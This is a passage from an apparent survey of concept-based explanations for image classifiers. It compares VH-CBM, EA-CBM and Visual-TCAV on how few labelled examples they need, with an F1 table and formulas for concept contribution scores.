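where $\rho$ is a distance learned from the data. A labelled picture at distance $\rho$ has a similarity of 0.61, and one three times as far away has 0.01, so it hardly counts. Debole and colleagues started with 40 labelled images and added 60 in each of five rounds, using the uncertainty estimates to choose which attributes to label. The table gives F1 scores for the attributes.

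| Dataset | Best model with machine labels | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | Ordinary CBM, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Skin lesions | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.86 |

Shapes3D provides the best evidence because the labels for its computer-drawn scenes are exact, and 340 images are only 0.7% of the training set. CUB is less informative because its 112 attributes usually have class-level labels, which VH-CBM could match by copying them from labelled birds of the same species. The skin-lesion "attributes" are seven diagnoses, which wouldn't help explain what a heat map highlights.

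VH-CBM's scores are also well calibrated: about 70% of the attributes it scores at 0.7 are present, which helps people decide which labels to trust. But VH-CBM computes one embedding for the whole image, so it produces no maps, and nobody has tested whether its scores depend on the right region. EA-CBM and VH-CBM thus reduce the need for different kinds of labels, and combining them seems an obvious next step.

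### A model already in use

All of these methods train a new model to score named attributes instead of translating the saliency maps of a classifier that a hospital or company already uses. Akash and colleagues object to concept bottleneck models in general for this reason, since replacing a classifier's final layer means that the explained model is no longer the deployed one. EA-CBM also retrains the last block of the image network. If the old classifier relied on ink in a photograph of a skin lesion and the new one doesn't, the problem won't appear in the new one's maps.

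A small labelled set can still help to explain the old classifier. De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024), in *Visual-TCAV*, use about 30 example pictures per concept and leave the classifier unchanged. The difference between the average channel values for the examples and for random pictures gives a weight $p_k$ for each channel $k$, and the weighted channels add up to a map of the concept, as in ConEx. To find out how much the concept contributed to class $c$, they compute

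$$a = \sum_{x,y} M(x,y)\sum_k p_k\, G_k^c(x,y),$$

where $M$ is the concept's map and $G_k^c(x,y)$ is the contribution of channel $k$ at that cell to the class score, with $M$, $p_k$ and $G_k^c$ rescaled and their negative values set to zero. The contributions come from Integrated Gradients, which adds up the gradient while the channels rise from zero to their actual values. Two concepts in the same place can get different values of $a$, because they weight the channels differently. In one case, a classifier mistook an ox for a dalmatian, and "spotted" accounted for more than half of the dalmatian score.

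De Santis and colleagues tested how many examples this needs. Using 30 pictures instead of 120 for "striped", or instead of 75 for "steeple", changed the contribution by less than 0.01 on average. Five pictures gave a rough estimate. Adding 30 unrelated pictures to the 30 examples made little difference. They tested only two concepts on one network. *FastCAV* (2025) recommends at least 60 examples, but either number is far smaller than a fully labelled dataset. For 112 attributes, 30 examples each would be 3,360 pictures at most.

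Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a concept direction falls roughly as $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random pictures. Random pictures need no labels, so this part of the error is easy to reduce, although *α-TCAV* (2026) cautions that steadier directions don't necessarily give steadier TCAV scores. A stable answer can still be wrong, because adding random pictures or concept examples won't remove a consistent bias, such as examples of lace that are all white.

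De Santis and colleagues checked the contributions by training networks on pictures of cucumbers, taxis and zebras with planted letter tags, much as Kim and colleagues had done with captions. The contributions tracked the networks' real reliance on the tags more closely than TCAV scores did. The researchers also had GPT-5 judge from the explanations whether the object or the tag mattered more. It was right 98% of the time with Visual-TCAV and 72% with Grad-CAM. That comparison favours Visual-TCAV, because its explanations named both concepts and gave a number for each. The tag and the object were also in different places, so the test doesn't show whether the method can separate attributes in the same place, such as a beak's colour and shape.

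Region labels might also improve the concept directions. When Yan and colleagues froze CLIP's image network and trained only the filters and the classifier, the CTS stayed within 4 points of the full model on every dataset. An analyst could train such filters on the features of a deployed classifier and use them in place of the averaged directions. This is untested. The frozen version also had labels on all its training images, and it was worse at predicting most attributes.

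A few hundred region labels would also be enough to test the old classifier directly. The analyst could remove the named region from a picture, separately remove a control region of the same size, and compare how much each removal lowers the class score. With 200 pictures, the share in which removing the named region lowers the score more would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

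The choice of pictures probably matters more than their number for separating colour from shape. An analyst who needs only 60 examples of lace can choose them in several colours and on several kinds of garment, which is rarely possible for a whole dataset. When Raman and colleagues trained on more of the possible combinations of attributes, an attribute's score varied less between pictures with the same true label. This offers some support for choosing varied pictures, but their more varied training sets also seem to have been larger, so variety may not explain all of the improvement.
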